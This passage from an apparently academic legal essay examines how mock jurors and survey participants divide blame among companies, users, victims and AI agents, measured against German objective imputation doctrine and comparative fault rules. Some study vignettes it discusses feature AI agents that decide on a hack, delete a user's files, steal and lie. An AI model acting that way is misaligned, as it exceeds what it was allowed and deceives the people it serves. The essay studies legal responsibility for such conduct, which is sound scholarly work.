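The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved even more fault onto the author and the editor, which left the author $15,000 worse off than under the first split, or $25,000 if the editor could not pay.

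Nguyen and colleagues define leakage as the shift of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user. They found leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), using a baseline in which the company absorbs the AI's whole share. In 40 of those 71, some of the AI's share went to the victim. The leakage rate falls to 27% if it excludes cases where the other parties' shares stay in the same proportion to one another.

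The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, because the higher one depends on the assumption that the company should answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for an employee. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, the court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. But a company that took every reasonable precaution may not deserve the AI's share, and sometimes the user was the person who should have watched the agent.

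A small increase in a victim's share of fault can greatly reduce compensation, because in some states a victim with any fault receives nothing, and in others the limit is 50%. When the researchers explained such rules, only ten of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before, which raised the compensation from nothing to $51,000. Best and Donohue found in 2012 that real juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where this ended the claim, though other differences between states might explain that.

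Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI each be liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss. This would protect the author if the editor had no money. It would not help when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim.

### Intuition and the three tests

Participants' judgments came fairly close to the test of impermissible risk when they compared people who had caused harm unintentionally. In 84% of such comparisons in the mock-juror study, they assigned at least as much fault to the party with the greater duty or ability to prevent the harm. Their judgments conflicted most clearly with the doctrine when they gave Henry an average of 49 points of blame in the story where he only talked about his campaign. Telling a chatbot about one's political plans creates no forbidden risk, so under objective imputation the losses are not attributable to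 him. Participants disagreed widely about Henry, but many clearly blamed him for more than the law would.

Few people treated the agent's choice as an intervening free act that broke the causal link to the humans behind it. They gave the developer that had tested too little 82 points for cause, although the AI had decided on the hack. This fits the German view that an agent cannot relieve anyone of responsibility. One exception was a mock juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror came much closer to the doctrine, reasoning that the AI could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it.

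People use foreseeability, but less strictly than lawyers do. Under the doctrine, the test is what a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected. Participants rated foreseeability lower for Henry when the story included the developer's poor testing, although he knew no less than before. They may have inferred that only experts could see the danger, or they may have adjusted the rating to fit the blame they wanted to assign. The mock jurors had to learn a more objective test, which was whether reasonable observers could foresee such harm from that kind of action. That test excludes what each party happened to know, whereas under German law the dealer's knowledge of the 3% figure would count against him.

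The studies provide the least evidence on how lay people judge whether the forbidden risk produced the harm. In the story about poor testing, experts believed that proper tests "could have anticipated the failure", which falls short of the near-certainty that German courts require. Participants still saw the developer as a major cause, which suggests that their view is closer to Roxin's risk-increase theory. To test this, researchers would have to vary the chance that a precaution would have worked, for instance by telling one group that the document check stops half of all forgeries and another that it stops nearly all.

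Criminal courts also do not divide guilt into shares. If the dealer and the developer both carelessly caused the worker's injury, each is fully guilty of it. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study rated each party separately, so they could have blamed both fully, but they still blamed Henry less when another party was involved. In a joint trial, each defendant could therefore benefit from the other's presence in a way the law does not intend.

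### How much this matters in court

None of these studies shows how people would judge the dealer. In Carro and Lagnado's stories the AI steals without deceiving anyone, and in the fake kidnapping a human scammer tells the lie. Kneer's robot lies, but to spare the manager an interruption rather than to make money. Participants read a few paragraphs online and answered alone, while jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. The mock jurors all had university degrees, which real jurors often lack. Even a perfect survey of what people think would not show what the law ought to be.

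Lay people's intuitions still matter where lay people help decide cases. English and American juries decide guilt in serious criminal trials and normally give no reasons, so an appeal court can rarely tell whether they blamed a user for the wrong thing. In Germany, a single professional judge would normally try the worker's injury case. On appeal to the regional court, two lay judges would sit with one professional. A conviction needs two thirds of the votes, so the lay judges together could convict or acquit against the professional's view, but the court would have to give written reasons for its verdict.

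Jury instructions are the obvious remedy where juries give no written reasons. The mock-juror study suggests that telling jurors an AI system cannot be at fault is not enough, because they then have to guess what to do with its share of the fault. A judge could instead tell them to ask what each person should have done about the risk that the agent would behave as it did. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help.
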